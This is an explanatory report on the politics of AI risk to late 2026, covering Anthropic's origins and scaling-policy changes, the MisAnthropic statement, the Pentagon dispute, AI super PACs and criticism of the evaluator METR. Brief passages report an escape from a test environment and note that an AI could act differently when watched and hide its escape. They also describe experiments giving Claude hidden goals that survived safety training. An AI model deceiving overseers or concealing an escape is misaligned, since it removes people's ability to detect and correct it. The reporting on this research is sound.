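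There is little evidence yet of how researchers reacted to the attack. AI Impacts collected its answers 19 months beforehand, so its 10 percent median cannot reflect their reaction. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. The sample was small, and Cybernews had no earlier answers from the same people to compare with.

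Incidents like this one could eventually supply some of the missing frequencies. If companies had to report every escape from a test environment, along with how many tests they had run, researchers could measure how often control fails and whether the failures get worse as models improve. But they could not extrapolate from small failures to extinction as astronomers do from small asteroids to large ones. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system could behave differently when watched, and one capable enough to hide its escape would be missing from the records.

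## Did people who feared AI speed up the race to build it?

People who feared AI helped to found OpenAI and two of its main rivals, DeepMind and Anthropic. Opponents of the safety movement cite this as a reason to ignore its advice. Some of the movement's own members are harsher, arguing that no later safety research could make up for the decisions to scale up OpenAI's GPT models so quickly and then to start a "safety-first" competitor that had to keep pace with them.

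In February 2023 Sam Altman made a similar point as a compliment, writing on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a man who had spent most of two decades warning about AI, but much of the claim is accurate.

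### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, he told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders insisted on an ethics board to oversee their technology. But they also had motives besides fear. Demis Hassabis wanted to understand intelligence and use it for science, and he might well have started an AI company without meeting Yudkowsky.

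The sale alarmed Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind. He has said he helped start OpenAI in 2015 as a counterweight to Google, because he thought its co-founder Larry Page did not take the danger seriously. Altman had written to him that May that someone other than Google should build AI first.

Five years later, some of OpenAI's staff had lost confidence in the company. Exame (2026) recounts that Dario and Daniela Amodei and their colleagues disagreed with its direction, including how it released and sold its models. They left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Each company's founders were responding to an existing developer, and in doing so they added another competitor.

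Safety researchers also made some of the technical advances that the companies now compete on. In 2017 Legg, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. They hoped it would help with alignment, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. In 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan and other future founders of Anthropic helped show that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, which gave companies a reason to spend far more on training. Christiano has argued that the training method sped up AI only slightly, because developers would soon have found other ways to make chatbots useful.

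### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy agreed to give OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money and hoped to influence how a leading developer approached safety and governance.

The people involved in the grant belonged to a small social circle. Dario Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI and were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this when it announced the grant.

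OpenAI raised about $130 million in total donations, and the grant made up nearly a quarter of that. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was $1 billion. The grant therefore helped OpenAI through its early years but paid for little of the computing behind ChatGPT. It probably also made OpenAI more respectable among people who worried about AI, some of whom went to work there.

The board seat had mixed results, and if the grant was meant to secure lasting influence over OpenAI, it failed. The seat did not stop OpenAI from creating a commercial subsidiary or taking Microsoft's money. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and the directors with links to effective altruism lost their seats in 2023 after voting to dismiss Altman.

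### The argument for being at the front

Anthropic's founders gave a practical reason for building powerful models. Kaplan told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" because researchers needed frontier models to experiment on. At the time, Evan Hubinger was planning to give a version of Claude the secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, then see whether standard training would remove the deception. In January 2024 he and his colleagues published results from similar experiments, in which safety training often failed to remove hidden behaviour. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models they tested.

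These results support Kaplan's view that researchers cannot learn everything from small models. But they do not show that safety researchers need to own a frontier AI company, because a developer can let outsiders study its models. Anthropic's founders could reply that OpenAI and Google might refuse access or ignore what the outsiders found.

Their other reason is that a responsible leader can change how its competitors behave. Dario Amodei calls this the race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's claim that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

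There is some public evidence that Anthropic's example led other companies to adopt safety policies. Anthropic published the first policy linking a model's abilities to the safeguards it requires in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and 16 companies made similar promises at a summit in Seoul. Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, since the British government had also been asking companies for safety policies.

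Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages other companies both to copy its precautions and to race towards superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. That conflicts with Anthropic's comment after the White House accord in September 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since conceded that the company could have handled that remark better.

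Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, thought his colleagues understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). People at almost any AI company could believe this about their own company, and the founders of several have believed it.

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested a less drastic step than closing Anthropic. According to Albergotti, he wanted the company to tell governments that it was well placed to handle the problem, but that "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence.

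### What would have happened without them

An example with invented figures shows why it is hard to calculate whether founding a cautious AI company reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose that risk is 10 percent if an ordinary company builds the first superintelligence and 6 percent if a cautious one does. A new cautious company with a one-in-four chance of being first would lower the overall risk by a quarter of 4 percentage points, or 1 point. But it would also make every other company hurry, and if that haste raised the risk by more than 1 point, founding the company would have increased the overall risk. Nobody can estimate the risk to within a point, let alone the effect of one more competitor on it.

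Much of the progress in AI did not depend on anyone who feared extinction. Geoffrey Hinton was not yet worried about superintelligence in 2012, when he and his students showed how well large neural networks could recognise images. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Chips were getting faster throughout this period.

Google had a capable chatbot by 2021 but kept it from the public. It rushed out a competitor only after ChatGPT attracted millions of users. OpenAI therefore probably brought forward public chatbots and the surge of investment that followed, perhaps by a year or two. Without DeepMind, Google might also have pursued general AI less single-mindedly. But someone would probably still have built such systems.

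Anthropic played a smaller part in the early race. It had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but used it for safety research and did not release it until March 2023. That decision counts against the idea that Anthropic started the chatbot race. It also shows that one company can achieve little by holding back, since OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway.

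Anthropic's later influence is harder to play down. Vox described a leaked 2023 presentation in which the company sought up to $5 billion to build models that "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". Anthropic was worth $4.1 billion at the time and about $1.5 trillion by November 2026. A company of that size affects how fast its rivals move, whatever its founders intended.

How much the early investors contributed is also disputed. Jaan Tallinn has argued that Anthropic could have started just as easily without his money and Dustin Moskovitz's. If so, their investments did little to speed up AI, but they also had little to offer in exchange for influence over the company. The evaluators in Tallinn's grant rounds regularly argue about whether a project will reduce the danger from AI or add to it.

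### Anthropic's distance from effective altruism

In 2025 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, one of the company's first employees, said she had met effective altruists there but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization".

The documented ties are much closer. Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog and was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate at least a tenth of one's income. Askell was the 67th. Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and by then Daniela Amodei's husband, joined Anthropic in January 2025.

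Effective altruism was also prominent in Anthropic's governance. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust was to gain the right to elect three of the five directors. Vox listed its five initial trustees as the head of Effective Ventures, a former managing director of GiveWell, the head of Evidence Action (a charity GiveWell has long supported), Christiano, and Jason Matheny of RAND. Vox noted that they came disproportionately from effective altruism.

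Anthropic is not an effective altruist organisation in the way GiveWell is. It sells software, and many of its employees have no connection to the movement. One employee who calls himself an effective altruist considered Anthropic much closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but much further from it than the movement's own organisations. He also thought the Wired quotations were misleading on their own.

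Anthropic had obvious reasons to avoid the effective altruist label after FTX, the OpenAI crisis and attacks from the White House. But Daniela Amodei's answer made its ties to the movement look like something to hide. The movement supplied Anthropic with founders, early investors, trustees and recruits, so it shares some responsibility for what the company does, good or bad.

That relationship may soon reverse. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and much of the money could go to AI safety. In its newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the Center for AI Safety argues that researchers already hold back criticism because they fear losing grants or jobs. That fear is plausible, although the newsletter is wrong to call Anthropic's leaders "roughly" the field's sole funder. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have been much larger donors.

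### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's founders had to explain what they would do if the race became too dangerous, and they answered with the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous microbes, and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. If a model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing such models until the safeguards caught up, even if competitors carried on.

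Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, removed that unilateral commitment. Exame reports that Anthropic now promises only to consider a delay, and only if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. Version 3 also added public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a promise to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts.

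Anthropic argued that if it alone stopped, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Kaplan told Time that the change was not a U-turn, and in one sense he was right, because the company had used nearly the same reasoning to justify its existence. But the old policy had limited that reasoning, and version 3 removed the limit. In a race with no clear leader, the new policy would not require anyone at Anthropic even to consider a delay.

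OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Companies can therefore copy each other's exceptions as well as their precautions. If every developer promises to be careful only as long as the others are, one careless company can free all the others from their promises.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She had always had a low opinion of the policy because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected ordinary errors and the harm people already do with chatbots, such as fraud. In his October exchange with Nathan Calvin, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz, who summarised the exchange, also recorded Calvin's complaint that a separate compliance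 framework contained no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Internal use matters a great deal if the danger comes from AI systems that help build their successors.

It may have been more honest for Anthropic to drop a promise it no longer expected to keep, but employees, customers and legislators had relied on that promise when deciding whether to trust the company. The change also weakens the case for having a cautious developer at the front of the race, since its main benefit was supposed to be that it would stop when others would not.

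### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The same group had organised the one-sentence warning about extinction that Dario Amodei signed in 2023. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". They also accused it of using safety as a brand while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suited it.

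The National counted at least 80 prominent signatories at the start. In *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, Frank (2026) put the number at about 430 by the following evening. The Center for AI Safety later reported more than 1,000.

The signatories included people who rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed, as did the leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name Beff Jezos, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also signed. Other signatories included Émile Torres, who thinks much the same ideology inspired both the companies and their doomsaying critics; Steven Pinker, who objects to spending money on AI risk; and Nobel laureates in economics and physics.

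The statement's wording made this possible because it attributes the warning about self-improving AI to Anthropic, so a signatory could consider the warning nonsense and still call the company hypocritical. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quoted Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, as saying that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. Such narrow agreement is not evidence that the signatories want the same thing done about Anthropic, and the statement contains no demand beyond rejecting the company's attempt to gain power.

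The charge about self-improving AI has good support. Mint reports that Anthropic told investors that a "virtuous cycle", in which each version of Claude helps build the next, could give it a competitive advantage. By September Claude was reportedly writing more than 90 percent of the company's code. Max Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn about self-improving AI in public but boast about it to investors "in private", though the statement he quoted was in a public filing.

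The word "quietly" is also unfair, because Anthropic published version 3 and Kaplan discussed it with Time. Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed, since it weakened some bills and supported others that bound it. The statement's introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, so the signatories were objecting less to the company's speed than to the difference between its speed and its reputation.

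Some signatories had their own interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor, and Hendrycks has advised it. Other critics did not sign, for different reasons. Exame, citing Gizmodo, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found the text too strong, and that Hendrycks said some organisations agreed privately but feared for their relationships or funding. Hendrycks's claim is hard to check because those organisations did not come forward.

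Opponents of AI regulation did not necessarily side with either camp. A commentary in Dossier described the dispute as between people who want Anthropic to control AI and people who want a government to control it, and accused both of distrusting the public. That description leaves out the accelerationists and open-source advocates who signed, though it fairly describes the international chip controls that Soares's institute wants.

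### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic did not immediately answer The National's questions about the statement. When Coxon resigned in September, a spokesperson had told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Anthropic also cited its Responsible Scaling Policy in its defence, seven months after removing the commitment to pause.

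The share offering raised about $81 billion, a record. An opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), estimated that nearly 600 employees had made more than $100 million each. As trading opened, Amodei said that avoiding the dangers "depends on the choices made by the people building AI".

He developed this idea on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the comparison of AI to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that developers can change the odds by how they train, inspect and hold back their models. This addresses the view that all companies at the frontier must be equally dangerous, but not Soares's view that nobody, however careful, yet knows how to build a superintelligence that would not kill everyone.

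The essay also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company would wait longer if its safeguards were still inadequate. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

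These are real sacrifices for a company in a close race, as were Anthropic's slow release of Claude Mythos and its refusal to drop restrictions on military use during its dispute with the Pentagon. But their size is hard to measure from outside. The company had released two new frontier models earlier in November, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and smaller research projects continued during the delay. Its shares rose 5 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors clearly did not panic, though one day's trading proves little.

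Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During the wait, it will not use the model to make later models more capable, but it may use it for safety research if it considers this safe. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. He seems to think Anthropic can't wait that long on its own. He still opposes a complete halt as impractical and undesirable.

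The delay at least tests the reasoning behind version 3, which assumed that rivals would keep going if Anthropic stopped. OpenAI had also taken steps since September to slow its most advanced work. If OpenAI and Google use Anthropic's six-week delay to pull ahead, Anthropic will have evidence that pausing alone is futile. If they slow down too, Anthropic will have dropped its pledge to pause just before learning that others might have followed.

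## How did AI risk become a fight in American party politics?

In 2023 politicians from both parties heard the warnings about AI together, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing licences for advanced models. In September 2026 the New York Post ran a cover story attacking Dario Amodei's "super-woke globalists", its term for people with ties to effective altruism. By then officials and columnists were using the movement's name as an accusation, though most Americans had probably never heard of it.

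### Vance in Paris and the fight over state laws

Vice-President JD Vance set out the new administration's position at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. He warned that too much regulation could kill a young industry, and suggested companies asking for rules might want to crush their future competitors. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House's science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

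Vance and Kratsios based their arguments on growth and competition. David Sacks made the dispute more personal by blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors and activists. This accusation had an obvious partisan use because the largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also gave heavily to Democrats. The conservative newsletter Dossier calls him a "Kamala Harris megadonor".

Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar from January 2025 until March 2026, so he spoke for the administration when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025. He then took a role on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which gives advice but does not run policy. He held that role when he helped persuade Trump not to sign the AI testing order in May 2026 and when he argued with Amodei in August.

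The administration's main legislative aim was federal preemption, which means replacing state laws with a federal law or policy. Congress had passed no general AI law, so most of the rules that companies faced or feared came from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the provision, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The amendment came from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, which had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. These Republicans wanted to keep their states' power to protect children, artists and consumers, and few of them were worried about extinction.

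Another attempt in Congress failed that autumn. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Platformer noted that in spring 2026 Trump officials were pressing fellow Republicans in the Nebraska and Tennessee legislatures to weaken or abandon bills on AI safety and transparency. The bills were similar to California's rules.

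### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, did more than any other quarrel to link effective altruism to the company. The department started using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers, and the two signed a $200 million contract in July. In September the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses".

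The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court petition in which Anthropic says it agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. It still refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and kills its targets without a human decision. This is Anthropic's own account of the talks, but both courts that later heard the case also treated these two limits as the central issue in the dispute.

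Negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down in February 2026. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, accused Anthropic of using the rhetoric of effective altruism as a cover for dictating to the military, and Trump called it a woke company of the radical left. In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The label allows the department to stop its contractors from using a supplier's products in their military work. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported the company's claim that the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in business.

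Neither limit depended on effective altruism. Civil liberties groups oppose mass surveillance, and human rights campaigners have spent years trying to ban autonomous weapons, both for reasons unrelated to longtermism. Hegseth's accusation was a better description of the Anthropic founders' background than of the disputed clauses.

OpenAI says its own contracts with the department have similar limits. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the department is willing to accept such limits from another supplier. The contracts may differ in who decides whether a particular operation breaks the rules, which would matter to a commander. OpenAI was also more deferential in tone, saying companies should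 help inform decisions on military AI but not make them alone.

The government also acted inconsistently. In May 2026, some officials were working to remove Anthropic's models from government within six months, while others were trying to give more agencies access to Claude Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. Platformer, whose columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, called this position "nonsensical".

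### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations separately, because Hegseth had relied on different laws. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, by a district judge | 25 September 2026, by an appeals court, 2–1 |
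| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes, in violation of the Constitution | No, it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The judge struck down the designation | The designation stands |

The Washington case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation, like the other acts listed, implied bad intent. The majority read the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she thought this law required malicious intent too.

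Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao then had to decide whether Hegseth's fears were reasonable. They relied on Claude's refusals to help one agency's researchers and on Anthropic's warning that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during combat. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. The government had also abandoned its claim that the company could alter the military's version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

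The firm warns that this reasoning could apply far beyond AI. It suggests that the government might use the same logic to call a logistics company a supply chain risk for refusing to send staff into a war zone without protection.

The two courts interpreted different statutes, but their findings about speech are harder to reconcile because they relied on the same events. The department had a practical reason to object to a supplier's veto over military operations, but it could have ended the contract and bought another company's model. A ban covering other contractors did much more damage to Anthropic, and Hegseth's attack on its beliefs gave the California judge good reason to suspect retaliation. The Washington majority accepted the department's claim that it had no less restrictive option.

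On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its supporters included former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A Trump-aligned think tank sided with the Pentagon and quoted Anthropic's own statements about the threat advanced AI poses to the world. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

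Contractors therefore face a partial ban. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California injunction still blocks the broader designation, while the Washington ruling lets the department exclude Anthropic from its contracts. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### Leading the Future and Public First

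While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon, people from the AI industry were financing opposing campaigns for Congress. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with the candidates it supports. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, with one arm for each party, that started in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors.

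Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, set up Public First to oppose it. In February 2026, the month of its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's advocacy arm. Critics who had accused effective altruists of working through think tanks could now point to open campaign spending by a company with documented ties to the movement.

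| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national law overriding state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Leading donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

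The results and spending figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, though Public First supplied its own figure. An independent tracker cited in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, counted only $79 million from AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger totals probably include spending that the tracker did not count, such as money for state races and advertising by groups that are not super PACs.

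The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the state's RAISE Act. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Together, that was roughly a fifth of what the two networks reported spending for the whole campaign.

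Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had kept a prominent author of AI regulation out of Congress but had not elected an opponent of regulation. It may still have frightened other state legislators, which is a reason for a super PAC to target one candidate. But Bores lost despite Public First's advantage of nearly two to one, so the race is weak evidence that money from either side decides such contests.

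Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### The November 2026 midterms

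Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins* reported at least 54 Senate seats and 228 House seats for the party, with a few races uncalled. Voters in exit polls ranked the economy as their top concern and the state of democracy second, so the result was not a referendum on AI.

AI was unpopular, however. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said it would do society more harm than good. Stan reported that voters had rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Many Democrats had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio.

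Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans the network supported in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost.

Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most of the Republicans Public First backed in close races lost, and a Democratic wave would have helped Wiener and Rutinel with or without its money.

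The networks' success rates are a poor measure of their influence. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, which explains much of its record of 41 wins. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general election races. Donating to a candidate who is sure to win can still buy access, but it does not ensure that the candidate will back the donor's positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

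AI money was only a small part of what technology donors spent. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, and the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC spent $166 million. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, thought members of Congress would now fear voters' views on AI more than the industry's money.

### The response to "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By then the argument over effective altruism had become much louder. On 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had led to television coverage of the fear of extinction, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slowing development of the most powerful models in steps.

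The first step was for every leading company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei named the nonprofit METR as an example. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic would start without waiting for others. The later steps were coordination among companies and, eventually, between countries, including China.

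Altman quickly agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI development, and he also promised to let evaluators in. Musk, who owns a competing AI company, posted that "Dario is right". Their support made the proposal more practical, since a slowdown by one company achieves little. It also made the proposal look more suspicious, because antitrust law is ordinarily meant to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

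Trump rejected a slowdown within days and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Dossier reported that Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging the government to regulate them and suggested their campaign might be a "Trojan horse" for protecting themselves from competition. He had voiced essentially the same suspicion in Paris 19 months earlier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, blamed effective altruism by name. Nvidia sells chips that companies would need less urgently in a slowdown, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the fears as "made up".

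Dossier compared the plan to a United Nations for AI and a climate treaty with China, and called it unilateral disarmament. The essay did include a unilateral step, which was to admit inspectors. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that Anthropic later delayed a model by at least six weeks, and that the company estimated its lead over the main Chinese developers at six to 12 months. If that estimate is right, a delay of this length would not lose the lead, though a longer one might. Nobody outside the Chinese companies can measure the gap precisely.

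The administration's rejection was also less complete than its language suggested. Trump had refused to slow AI down, but on 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, a voluntary version of the first step in Amodei's essay.

### The attack on METR

Amodei's choice of METR was easy for his opponents to attack. The New York Post ran its cover story four days after the essay, and other conservative outlets repeated the story's findings. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) described effective altruism as a "cultish movement" that puts the global good ahead of individual people.

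Their case began with METR's origins in a group led by Paul Christiano, Amodei's former colleague and housemate. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and had ties to effective altruism as a student. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) adds that METR employs former Anthropic staff.

Some coverage pointed to family ties. Townhall reported that METR's leaders include people with family connections to Christiano. The Blaze brought up Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving.

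In a viral post, the writer Kevin Bass claimed that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic help finance foundations that support METR, and that METR's funding therefore depends on the success of a company it evaluates. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not check Bass's claims, reported that the post had drawn nearly 5 million views. Forbes had estimated that Moskovitz and his wife gave a nonprofit up to 0.8 percent of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, that stake would have been worth as much as $7.7 billion.

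Moskovitz replied that the shares belonged entirely to the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and brought them "no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient. These answers deal with personal profit, but a foundation can give away more when its investments rise. Establishing Bass's claim would require tracing money from the Anthropic stake to METR and showing that it affected METR's findings. The available tax filing for Good Ventures does not list Anthropic by name.

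METR denies that these connections make it friendly to the companies. Its main defence is that it accepts no money from the AI companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees. Its donors also include large foundations with no special link to effective altruism, such as Packard and the Pew Charitable Trusts. In August METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, so it does not urgently need any one donor's support. But it depends on the companies for access to models and for large amounts of free computing power to run its tests.

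METR had already acknowledged part of the social problem when it disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it worked in a research centre that also housed some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and praises its candour, but argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. An auditor who had lived with or dated people at a client company would normally have a conflict of interest.

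Gyges also makes an objection that doesn't depend on any ties between METR and effective altruism. A bank supervisor can use the government's authority to force a bank to act, whereas Anthropic can withdraw any power METR has over it, and METR has too few staff for the job. A law that protected evaluators' access and let them report directly to a regulator would do more to address this objection than replacing METR with people from another social circle.

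Independent evaluators are hard to find. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that had published an open letter demanding "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found that its members shared many donors and staff. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another member organisation. Bak-Coleman considers extinction claims the work of cranks, but his point about overlapping staff does not depend on that view.

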